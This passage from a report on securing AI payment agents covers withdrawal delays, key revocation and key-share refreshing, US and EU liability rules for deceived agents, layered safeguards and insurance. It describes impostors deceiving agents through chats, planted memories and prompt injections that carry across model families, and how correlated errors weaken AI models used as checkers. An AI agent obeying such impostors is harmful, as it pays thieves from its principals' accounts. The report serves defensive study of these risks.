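Here *D* is the time until somebody recognises the withdrawal as false, *R* is the time needed to fetch the cancelling key and record the cancellation on the blockchain, and *T* is the waiting period. If the owner checks alerts only during office hours, a thief's withdrawal request at 5 p.m. on Friday will go unseen until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. A 48-hour delay would fail, while a 72-hour delay would leave eight hours to respond. If Monday were a public holiday, the 72-hour delay would fail too.

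The vault protects the reserve much better against sudden theft than against slow theft. If an impostor takes 100 dollars a day from the agent's wallet, the refills look routine and the owner has no reason to cancel them. Refills therefore need their own limit and an independent check. Syed and colleagues note that without these, a thief can empty a small wallet each time the firm refills it.

Donnelly (2026) calculates in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that most of the money stolen from Binance left in about twenty minutes, including some 2.53 billion dollars in a single transaction. Binance's own operations then kept adding money to the captured wallet. A delay on every withdrawal would have given staff time to react, but exchanges keep such wallets so that customers can withdraw quickly. It would be better to hold less in the fast wallet and delay its refills.

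Miller (2026), in *Binance Introduces Withdraw Protection to Combat Coercion Threats*, describes a related lock that Binance introduced in June 2026 for customers' own accounts. It blocks all of a customer's blockchain withdrawals for one to seven days, 48 hours by default. Support staff can't lift the lock, so an impostor can't get it removed by persuading them. Unlike a vault, the lock also blocks every genuine withdrawal, and the money is exposed again when the lock ends.

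For a payments agent, delaying only the first payment to each new payee is more practical. Many suppliers allow 30 days to pay, so a 48-hour hold causes the firm little trouble and gives the owner time to phone the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. A changed account number should count as a new payee, and the payment should not go out when the hold ends unless a person has checked it.

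Holds don't suit purchases through x402, because an offer may expire after 60 seconds. The firm could make these purchases from a separate wallet that never contains more than a few dollars.

Delaying changes to the rules also helps. The firm could let a cut to the spending limit take effect at once but hold any increase for three days, during which a second person could cancel it. A thief who took over the owner's device then couldn't raise the limit and spend the money on the same afternoon.

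### Revoking an agent's permission

When the firm discovers a theft, it first has to stop the agent from getting new signatures. Wang requires the owner's device to sign any order to freeze or unfreeze the wallet, just as it signs changes to the rules, so an impostor can't lift the freeze by persuading the agent. The firm should be able to freeze the wallet from more than one device, in case the thief controls the owner's.

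A freeze does not invalidate signatures that have already left the wallet. Each transaction from a blockchain account has a number, and You et al. show that an ordinary signed transfer stays valid until the account uses that transfer's number. Until then, anyone who has the signed transfer can submit it. The owner can cancel it by sending a different transaction with the same number first, but has to revoke any allowances separately.

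A thief can also stay in control after the keys change. Since May 2025, an Ethereum account has been able to sign a note that places it under the rules of a chosen program. Donnelly reports that the Binance attacker wrote a program that accepted commands only from the attacker, then submitted fifty notes signed by Binance's busiest Ethereum wallet. Each note had to contain the wallet's next transaction number, which was changing every few seconds, so the attacker had prepared notes with a range of numbers, and one matched.

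After the first sweep, the attacker needed no further signatures from Binance. The same signed permission let the attacker take 780 million USDC, and then another 43 million, from a linked account. Changing keys does not cancel such a permission. The wallet's original key has to sign another one to cancel it, so a firm that destroys the old key too early could make its position worse.

The firm also needs to know what it has already spent. If the wallet service signs a payment and then loses its connection, the payment may still go through. Syed and colleagues keep its amount in the running total until the blockchain either settles the payment or makes it impossible. Otherwise the agent could spend the same part of the budget twice.

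### Recovery after a compromise

If an impostor deceived the agent without stealing a key, replacing the key does not remove the cause. The firm has to find out whether the impostor took over the owner's account, planted a false memory or altered the supplier list. It can then rebuild the agent from clean instructions and restore supplier details from the original contracts. Restoring everything from an old backup is risky because it might also bring back limits and permissions that the owner had since withdrawn.

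After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Replacing credentials after the first break-in that June had not been enough.

If a thief has stolen one share of a divided key, the holders can replace all the shares without changing the key or the account. In the earlier example, they add the values of a random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, while the secret is still 7. A thief who combined the old share 10 with the new share 6 would get:

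7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100 = 1 (mod 11)

Refreshing the key shares works only if the thief has fewer shares than a signature needs and the holders delete their old ones. If two shares are enough to sign, a thief with two old shares can calculate the key, and the firm must then move its money to a new account.

### Lost keys, absent signers and slower payments

In a two-of-two arrangement, losing either share makes the money inaccessible unless there is a backup. A two-of-three arrangement survives the loss of one share, but it gives a thief another share to steal.

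The extra holder also helps keep payments running. If each of three holders is available 99% of the time and their failures are independent, an account that needs two particular holders will be unable to pay for about seven days a year, compared with less than three hours for an account that accepts any two of the three. Actual downtime depends mostly on what the holders have in common, such as a cloud provider or a holiday.

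Strict checks also delay genuine payments. When Syed and colleagues gave 1% of otherwise valid requests out-of-date security evidence, their program held exactly those requests. At that rate, the small firm would have to sort out two payments every five days. The checks took about a quarter of a millisecond, excluding signing and network traffic, so most of the delay would come from people and deliberate waiting periods.

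A long vault delay can force the firm to keep more money in the agent's wallet, where the vault does not protect it. If a refill takes 72 hours and the firm requests one only when it needs the money, the wallet must contain at least three days' spending, or 7,200 dollars. A 24-hour delay would let the firm keep much less there, but somebody would have to check the alerts at weekends. The firm can avoid some of this trade-off by scheduling refills several days ahead, if it can predict its bills.

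## Who bears the loss when a deceived agent pays

Suppose an impostor persuades the small firm's agent to pay a new supplier 190 dollars at a time, and the firm discovers the fraud after ten payments. By then the impostor has taken 1,900 dollars and probably moved it. Who bears the loss depends mainly on the kind of account the agent paid from and whether the payments legally count as authorised.

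No court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a case. In January 2026, *Agentic AI Payments*, a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. In November, Chargeflow, a company that sells software for payment disputes, wrote that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents. Who bears the loss therefore depends on older laws, which mostly assume that a person makes the payment.

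### A consumer's bank account in the United States

The first case is a private individual whose agent pays from a personal bank account. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that interprets the regulation, defines an unauthorised transfer in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and that brings the consumer no benefit.

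The impostor's payments seem to fit the definition, but it excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has "furnished" with an *access device*, such as a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer. The exclusion applies until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The consumer is then fully liable. If an agent is like the co-worker, its owner loses all 1,900 dollars.

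The exclusion doesn't apply if a thief obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's examples include a caller who poses as the bank and tricks a consumer into revealing a login code, a fraudster who steals account details from a company the consumer shared them with, and a hacker who breaks into a consumer's phone and pays from the mobile wallet. A consumer's carelessness doesn't increase their liability.

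An impostor who deceives an agent falls between these examples and the co-worker. The impostor never obtained the access device, because the agent kept and used it. A bank could argue that the agent made the transfers and that the owner had willingly given it access. The owner could reply that the agent is only software, like the wallet on the hacked phone, and that the impostor initiated the transfers. This reply is stronger if the thief broke into the agent's control panel, as in the AIxbt case, than if a stranger asked the agent for money. Neither the regulation nor the CFPB's examples settle whether software can be a "person" with access, or who initiates a transfer that an agent makes on a stranger's orders.

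Lawyers disagree about who is likely to bear the loss. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled", because a user who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what follows. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association asks what happens if somebody compromises the agent, but leaves the question open. Goodwin's view is persuasive for an agent that misunderstands its owner, which closely resembles the co-worker who goes too far. It is less persuasive when an impostor deceives the agent, a case Goodwin doesn't discuss.

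If the transfers are unauthorised, the owner loses at most 50 dollars by reporting them within two days of discovery and at most 500 by reporting them within 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. The bank would refund at least 1,850 of the 1,900 dollars in the first case and 1,400 in the second. The 60 days run from when the bank sends the statement showing the transfer, and after that there is no cap on further losses. An owner who overlooks a few payments of 190 dollars on a statement could therefore lose protection against later ones.

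The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, and it can't use its terms of service to take away the consumer's rights under the Act.

Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised payments at 50 dollars. But it treats a payment as authorised if the person making it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe, so it could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the false supplier delivered nothing, the cardholder could separately dispute the charge on that ground. Merchants usually bear the cost of such disputes, according to Goodwin. Here the merchant is the thief, so the company that processed its card payments may have to bear the loss.

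### A business's bank account in the United States

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the small firm's agent pays by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. Under Article 4A, who bears the loss depends less on what the firm wanted than on whether the bank made the checks that it and the firm had agreed on.

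Under Arizona's version, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment order binds the customer "whether or not authorized" if the customer and the bank agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. If the agreed procedure is that the agent's server signs each order with a credential the firm has registered, all ten of the impostor's orders pass.

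The firm could argue that the procedure was not commercially reasonable for payments by an AI agent. Courts weigh the customer's circumstances, including the size and frequency of its usual payments, against the procedures the bank offered and those similar customers use. The argument would probably fail if the bank had offered approval by phone for every new payee and the firm had refused in writing because it did not want to interrupt its agent.

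Article 4A also lets a customer recover if it can prove that the breach didn't come from its own side. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, the customer can't recover this way if the person behind the order got access to its transmitting facilities, or got information from a source it controlled that helped to breach the procedure, even if the customer wasn't at fault. An impostor who sends orders through the firm's own agent has arguably used the firm's transmitting facilities, so the firm would probably bear the whole 1,900 dollars. The answer is less clear if another company hosts the agent, because the two sides could dispute who controlled it.

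The firm can improve its position in advance by instructing the bank in writing to restrict which orders it accepts. Article 4A requires the bank to comply unless the instruction conflicts with their agreement. If the firm has validly told the bank to pay only listed suppliers and the bank pays an unlisted one, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to make the order binding. A payee list held only in the firm's own policy engine may stop the payment, but if it fails, the bank hasn't violated any instruction.

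### A bank account in the European Union

The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the provider. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer can lose up to 50 euros of the payment, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the provider didn't require strong customer authentication, the consumer loses nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

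A payment of 190 euros is too large for the low-value exemption, so the provider would usually have to authenticate the payer. The dispute would then depend on how the agent passed the check. If the agent could supply both factors itself, the provider's records would show a correctly authenticated payment, but under the directive that doesn't necessarily prove the payer consented. The provider could also argue that the payer was grossly negligent in giving software both factors.

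Businesses have weaker protection because the directive lets them waive many of these rules in their contract with the provider. Some countries extend the consumer rules to very small businesses, so the small firm's protection could depend on where it is based.

A new Payment Services Regulation is to replace much of the directive. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed on it in November 2025, but its rules apply only after a long transition, so the directive still governed payments in late 2026. The agreed text gives consumers a right to a refund when a fraudster poses as their payment provider. That right doesn't obviously cover fraud in which an impostor poses as the *owner* and deceives the owner's software. The agreement also extends checks that the payee's name matches the account, but a thief who opens an account in the false supplier's name would pass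 them.

The UK is reviewing its own rules. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists a Treasury response on authentication and agent payments as due in the last quarter of 2026.

### Stablecoin transfers

The firm has the least protection because its 50,000 dollars are in stablecoin. When the wallet signs a transfer on a blockchain, no bank receives a payment order, so Article 4A doesn't protect the firm. Even for consumers, it is uncertain whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency, as the Consumer Bankers Association points out. The association, whose members earn money from cards, also warns that agents looking for lower fees may choose payment systems with weaker protection than cards.

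The firm can ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the thief's address. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize coins, but it doesn't require them to refund a victim on request. Getting an order takes time, and the thief may have moved the coins by then. Even if a freeze succeeds, the firm has to establish its right to the coins before it can get them back.

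The firm might instead seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent or the wallet. Goodwin expects courts to decide such disputes case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, since lawyers are expensive and providers' contracts often require arbitration. A firm that has lost 1,900 dollars faces similar obstacles and will probably bear the loss.

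### Banks and card networks take positions

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published a joint warning about shopping agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks said customers were keen to use agents but didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to turn to if something went wrong. They also worried that agents might enter card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

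Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) blocked third-party personal agents from its online banking in October. Bank of Montreal doesn't permit them either, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). An internal RBC memo mentioned actions beyond what clients expect and exposure to legal liability, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026).

RBC promises in *Always Practice Safe Banking* to reimburse customers who can show they were defrauded or tricked, if they report it immediately and cooperate. A customer could argue that this covers a trick played on their agent, so RBC has a financial reason to be cautious.

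The opposing view is that blocking agents pushes customers to share their passwords. If a bank offers agents no approved way in, a customer can give an agent a password and let it log in as the customer. The bank then can't give the agent narrower permissions, and in the US the customer may have "furnished" an access device. Forster (2026), in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*, notes that agents could save customers money, which gives them a reason to persist. US banks have already found unvetted agents in customers' accounts, according to Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

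That shows customers use agents without their bank's approval, but not that blocking makes them do it more often. A block also stops some agents that already have a password, if the bank can recognise them. The objection is strongest where the bank offers no alternative, such as a separate login that lets agents pay only listed suppliers.

Card networks have mostly admitted agents under conditions. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records. Goodwin points out that following these rules protects a company from the network's fines but not from its customers' claims. American Express introduced purchase protection for agents in April 2026. EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework in September for establishing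 that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent.

### How liability affects the choice of safeguards

In a dispute over authorisation, a record the owner signed for that exact payment is useful evidence. The bank has a strong case if the owner's phone signed the amount and the payee, and the owner has a strong case if the bank's rules required such a signature and none exists. A chat log is much weaker evidence because the impostor's messages may look exactly like the owner's. Goodwin advises that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough, and that the record should show what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions.

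The impostor's payments are below the firm's 200-dollar threshold, so the owner signed none of them individually, and the best evidence is the mandate. A mandate to "pay suppliers up to 200 dollars" supports the argument that the firm authorised the payments, while one that lists the permitted suppliers shows that the agent exceeded its authority. Such a list would help in a claim against the agent's provider, but under Article 4A the order may still bind the firm. A restriction that the bank has accepted in writing therefore protects a US business better than a private record of what the owner wanted.

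Liability also affects who will pay for a safeguard. If a check costs *c* a year and prevents an expected loss of *L*, a party that bears a share *s* of the loss has a direct financial reason to buy it only when:

*c* < *s* × *L*

Suppose a check costs 300 dollars a year and prevents 1,000 dollars of expected losses. It is worth buying overall, but not for a bank that bears 20% of the losses, because the bank would save only 200 dollars. Under Article 4A, a bank that follows a reasonable procedure bears almost none of the losses, so the firm has to buy the check itself or negotiate for it. If Regulation E treats the impostor's payments as unauthorised and the consumer reports them promptly, the bank bears at least 97% of the 1,900 dollars and has good reason to check new payees.

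Making banks liable doesn't guarantee better checks, however, because a bank can also avoid the loss by refusing agents altogether.

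## How far the layers add up

Whoever bears the loss, it is better to stop the theft, and the usual advice is to put several safeguards between the agent and the money. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An impostor can sometimes deceive the agent, and nobody can rule this out by improving the model.
2. Every other safeguard can fail too.
3. If a payment needs the consent of several safeguards, an attacker has to defeat all of them.
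4. A firm can arrange its safeguards so that whatever defeats one leaves the others working.
5. Therefore, a firm can arrange its safeguards so that no single compromise moves the money.

The cases and tests described so far support the claims that agents fail and that safeguards fail, and the third premise is true by definition. The fourth premise, that safeguards can fail separately, is the doubtful one.

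The argument goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, *separation of privilege*, is that a lock should need two keys where feasible, with different people, programs or organisations responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham and give bank safe-deposit boxes as an everyday example.

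In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described how businesses apply the same idea to people through *separation of duty*. A company divides a purchase into steps, such as placing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment, and gives each step to a different employee. An employee who did every step could order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrived. A payments agent that reads the invoice, matches it to an order and sends the money recombines those duties. Clark and Wilson also noted that employees can defeat the separation by conspiring.

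### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose three checks each miss 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of attacks, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that 1% of attacks exploit something the checks have in common, such as a supplier list that all three read, and so get past every one of them. If *q* is the share of attacks with such a common cause, *p* the rate at which each check misses other attacks and *n* the number of checks, then:

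joint miss rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *pⁿ*

| Checks | No common cause | Common cause in 0.1% of attacks | Common cause in 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 17 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 286 | 1 in 80 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 889 | 1 in 99 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 994 | 1 in 100 |

With a 1% common cause of failure, a fourth check adds almost nothing, while reducing the common cause to 0.1% makes three checks nine times better. Two checks with no common cause also beat any number that share the 1% fault. A second check is worth having even if it is not fully independent, but after that a firm gains more from making its checks more independent than from adding another.

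A small correlation between checks is enough to produce a 1% common cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical comparison of one AI agent with several, includes a simple case in which the joint failure rate is at least the correlation between the agents' errors multiplied by one agent's error rate. By that formula, checks that each miss 5% and have a correlation of 0.2 would all fail together at least 1% of the time.

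A firm can look for common causes before an attack. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose listing every fault that could mislead an approver, then finding the smallest number of faults that together could mislead enough approvers to release an action. If that number is one, the system has a single point of trust. In their example, an action needs approval from three of five approvers, but three of the five read the same out-of-date data, so that one fault is enough to release the action.

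Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't help, because the same three can still approve. The firm has to require more approvals or give the reviewers separate evidence. He and Yu also prove that discovering another shared dependency can lower the number but never raise it. For example, two reviewers who use different services look independent until somebody finds that both services query one database. Any such count is therefore only as accurate as the list of faults used to calculate it. The paper offers proofs and simulations but does not measure how often real reviewers fail together.

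### Using a second AI as the checker

The protection a second language model adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. It is attractive as an extra layer because it costs little to run and isn't subject to fatigue, as a human reviewer is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

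For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both accept the same false claim in terms of their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

joint error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One study tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted a false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

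Correlation matters more at lower error rates. If two checkers each accept 5% of false payments and err independently, both accept 1 in 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 1 in 51, and at 0.26, both accept 1 in 67. Choosing a model from another company helps, but it restores little of the protection lost to correlation.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

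9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People disagree on many of the items, so models would do better at comparing two account numbers. But the corresponding figure for human annotators on Kohli's three datasets was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which suggests that the models resembled one another more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

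Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all members of a group fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The excess is consistent with a common cause, though the count is small and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

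Some evidence suggests that a second model helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one AI. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and a different one found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

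None of these studies involved payments, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Someone who can practise on several models will look for a deception that works on all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack strategies that carried over between model families in a public contest with 13 models. The APort Vault results are more encouraging, since no attack on its restricted levels deceived more than five of 14 models.

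The second model's input probably matters more than its maker. Like a human approver, the model needs a fixed description of the payment and evidence the agent can't edit. If it relies on the impostor's chat to learn what the owner wants, He and Yu would count the two models as one witness.

The second model should also have a veto instead of a vote, so that it can stop a payment when it detects a problem the other models miss. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If three checkers each wrongly refuse 2% of genuine payments, independently, the small firm would have to sort out more than two of its 40 payments every day, on average.

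### The impostor against five set-ups

The small firm's example shows what each layer adds. In this scenario, an impostor has deceived the agent but holds no key. The firm compares payments with invoices once a week, and it stops the agent on the day the cap first blocks a genuine payment. Each set-up keeps the safeguards of those above it. In the last one, the contract that holds the money also delays any payment to a new address by 24 hours.

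| Set-up | Maximum loss in a week through the deceived agent | What else the attacker must compromise to take everything | Cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $50,000 | Nothing | None |
| Review of payments above $200 | $50,000, in 250 payments | Nothing | A person reads the larger payments |
| Payee list and $3,000 daily cap | $6,600, only through listed suppliers | The policy engine, or an account that can change its rules | Someone adds each new supplier, and the cap blocks genuine payments about one day in 44 |
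| Bound approval for new payees | $6,600, only through listed suppliers | The gateway that holds the payment credentials, or the owner's phone | The owner checks and approves each new supplier on the phone |
| Independent co-signer and 24-hour delay | $6,600, only through listed suppliers | Both signers, while nobody cancels for 24 hours | New suppliers wait a day, and payments stop if either signer is unavailable |

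An impostor could take 6,600 dollars, compared with 4,200 if they stayed hidden all week. For six days, the impostor takes the 600 dollars a day that genuine payments leave under the cap. On the last day before the weekly check, they no longer need to hide and take the full 3,000. Because the money can go only to listed suppliers, the impostor also needs an accomplice at one of them or a way to collect the goods.

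The payee list and the cap account for the whole reduction in the second column. The later layers don't stop a deceived agent from making payments that every rule permits, but they increase the number of separate break-ins needed to empty the account, as the third column shows. Approval also lets the firm accept new suppliers without loosening the list, though it adds the risk that a busy owner will approve a fake supplier.

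The fourth set-up is weaker than it looks if the owner uses one phone both to instruct the agent and to approve its payments, because a thief who controls that phone doesn't have to deceive anybody. In the fifth set-up, a second person has a day to cancel the thief's payment, and the co-signer should accept higher limits only if that person also agrees. Without this rule, the phone would be a single point of trust for both signers.

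The co-signer may not be worth buying. Suppose the chance of a break-in at the gateway is 1% a year. With 50,000 dollars in the account, the expected loss is 500 dollars a year, so a co-signer that cost 1,000 dollars a year would not pay for itself. Keeping only 10,000 dollars within the agent's reach would cut the expected loss to 100 dollars a year without any new technology. For a company whose agents control five million dollars, the expected loss is 50,000 dollars a year, and the co-signer looks cheap by comparison.

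### Something always has to be trusted

One objection to layering is that it only moves the trust somewhere else. Somebody has to register the owner's phone, and an impostor who registers their own phone instead can give valid approvals from then on. A flaw in the contract that holds the money could also let a thief bypass both signers.

The objection is correct. Layers do not remove the need for trust, but a firm can reduce how much depends on each trusted part. Two people can confirm a new phone through different channels, and a waiting period before the phone can approve anything gives the real owner time to object. Reducing dependence on the contract is harder because both signers rely on it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protective mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line and publishing the design so that outsiders can examine it. The firm could also divide its reserve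 equally between two unrelated contracts, so that a flaw in one exposes only half the money.

A deceived agent can always spend what the rules allow, so the firm can only promise that no single compromise will move more than an amount it has chosen. That promise covers only the faults that someone thought to list. Before the Bybit theft, the account would have looked safe if the list had included the signers but not the website they all used.

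### Delay, faults and habituation

Each added layer also brings drawbacks. Mao and colleagues, who favour layered defence, acknowledge that multi-signature accounts and secure hardware may be too slow for agents that trade at high frequency. More layers also mean more software that can break or contain a flaw. Separation of privilege is therefore in tension with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *economy of mechanism*, which is to keep the design as simple and small as possible.

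People may also check less carefully when they know that others will check after them. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of attacks together miss 0.25%. If adding a third made all three checkers relax until each missed 14%, together they would miss 0.27%, leaving the firm slightly less safe than with two. Nobody has measured this effect for agent payments, so the 14% is roughly the break-even point, not an estimate of how much checkers relax.

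Software doesn't relax in this way, which is another reason to save people's attention for unfamiliar payees and changes to the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *psychological acceptability* holds that people make fewer mistakes when a safeguard matches their own idea of what they are protecting. An owner can judge "pay 1,800 dollars to a supplier you have never used" much more easily than a string of contract data.

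These drawbacks favour using only a few layers, chosen because they fail in different ways. For the small firm, the payee list and cap come first, followed by approval for new payees. Whether to add a co-signer depends on how much money the agent can access.

### Keeping agents away from accounts

A firm could avoid the problem by letting the agent prepare payments and having a person send them. An impostor who deceived the agent would then get only a draft. This arrangement is supported by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, which says a program should get only the powers its job requires. Many agents that research suppliers or draft orders don't need to sign anything. If the firm's bookkeeper spent a minute on each of the 40 daily payments, the work would take 40 minutes a day.

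That is a strong case for large or unusual payments, and the set-ups in the table already send some of those to a person. It is weaker for routine ones. The firm would be replacing a cap with a bookkeeper prone to approval fatigue, and the agent may have prepared the false invoice along with the draft. Sending each payment by hand also makes no sense for x402 purchases of a cent or less. The dispute over banks that block agents also suggests that some people will hand over their passwords if they have no approved alternative.

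### Relying on one strong device

Another option is a single hardware device that stores the key, shows each payment on its own screen and signs only when the owner presses a button. A thief can't copy the key over the internet, the agent can't press the button, and an expert can inspect the small amount of software inside. The device satisfies economy of mechanism better than any stack of services. The theorem on trusted devices shows that an owner with a compromised computer needs a device like this.

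Even with such a device, an owner who trusts a false invoice will sign a false payment. Anyone who steals the device and its PIN can pay without defeating any other defence, and an owner who loses it needs a recovery method, which becomes another target. Forty button presses a day would also bring back habituation. A hardware device is a good choice for approving new payees and higher limits, as one layer alongside a spending cap enforced by software.

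### Insuring the losses

A firm might decide that some theft is inevitable and buy insurance. The most developed proposal is the Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, published in April. It sets rules for a job that one party gives to another party's agent:

1. The parties sign an agreement that states the task, the payment, the deadlines and how to judge success.
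2. The customer's fee goes into *escrow*, where a third party or a program holds it until the agent has delivered.
3. If the agent needs the customer's own money before anyone can judge the result, as in currency trading, an underwriter can assess the risk and charge a premium. It may require the agent's provider to deposit collateral.
4. If the job fails in a way the agreement covers, the underwriter compensates the customer and recovers part of the cost from the collateral.

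The best argument for insurance is that every technical safeguard leaves some risk, and only compensation restores the money after a theft. An underwriter that pays for losses also has a reason to demand good safeguards, which would help where the law leaves a bank with no financial reason to provide them. Hua and colleagues present the standard as a complement to technical protection. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they see accurate pricing of the risk as the real bottleneck. Several of them work for companies that build agent payment systems, so they have an interest in the standard's adoption.

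The standard doesn't fit impersonation well. The agreement defines what counts as failure, but an impostor posing as the customer may have written the task. The agent would then deliver exactly what the agreement required, and the real owner might have no failure to claim for. A policy would have to cover false instructions explicitly, and the insurer would want evidence of who gave them, which a record of bound approvals could supply.

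The other difficulty with insurance is that, as with the layers, a single cause can produce many failures at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing 5,000 dollars in a year, expects to pay 50,000 dollars. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than twice that. But if one flaw in a widely used model causes every client to lose that amount, it will pay five million dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. It recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at those suppliers for now, because the risk is currently uninsurable. A firm could therefore have no cover for the fault most likely to defeat all its AI checkers at once.

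Even ordinary cover is uncertain. According to Trout and colleagues, most insurance for agents is "silent", meaning that older policies neither mention agents nor exclude them, and insurers have begun to add exclusions. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, but the warning about scarce cover fits the pricing problem that Hua and colleagues describe.

Where a firm can buy insurance, safeguards lower the premium. If the chance of a successful impersonation is 5% a year and the whole 50,000 dollars is at risk, the premium has to be at least 2,500 dollars to cover the expected loss. The payee list and the daily cap limit what the impostor can take before the weekly check to 6,600 dollars, which reduces the minimum premium to 330 dollars.
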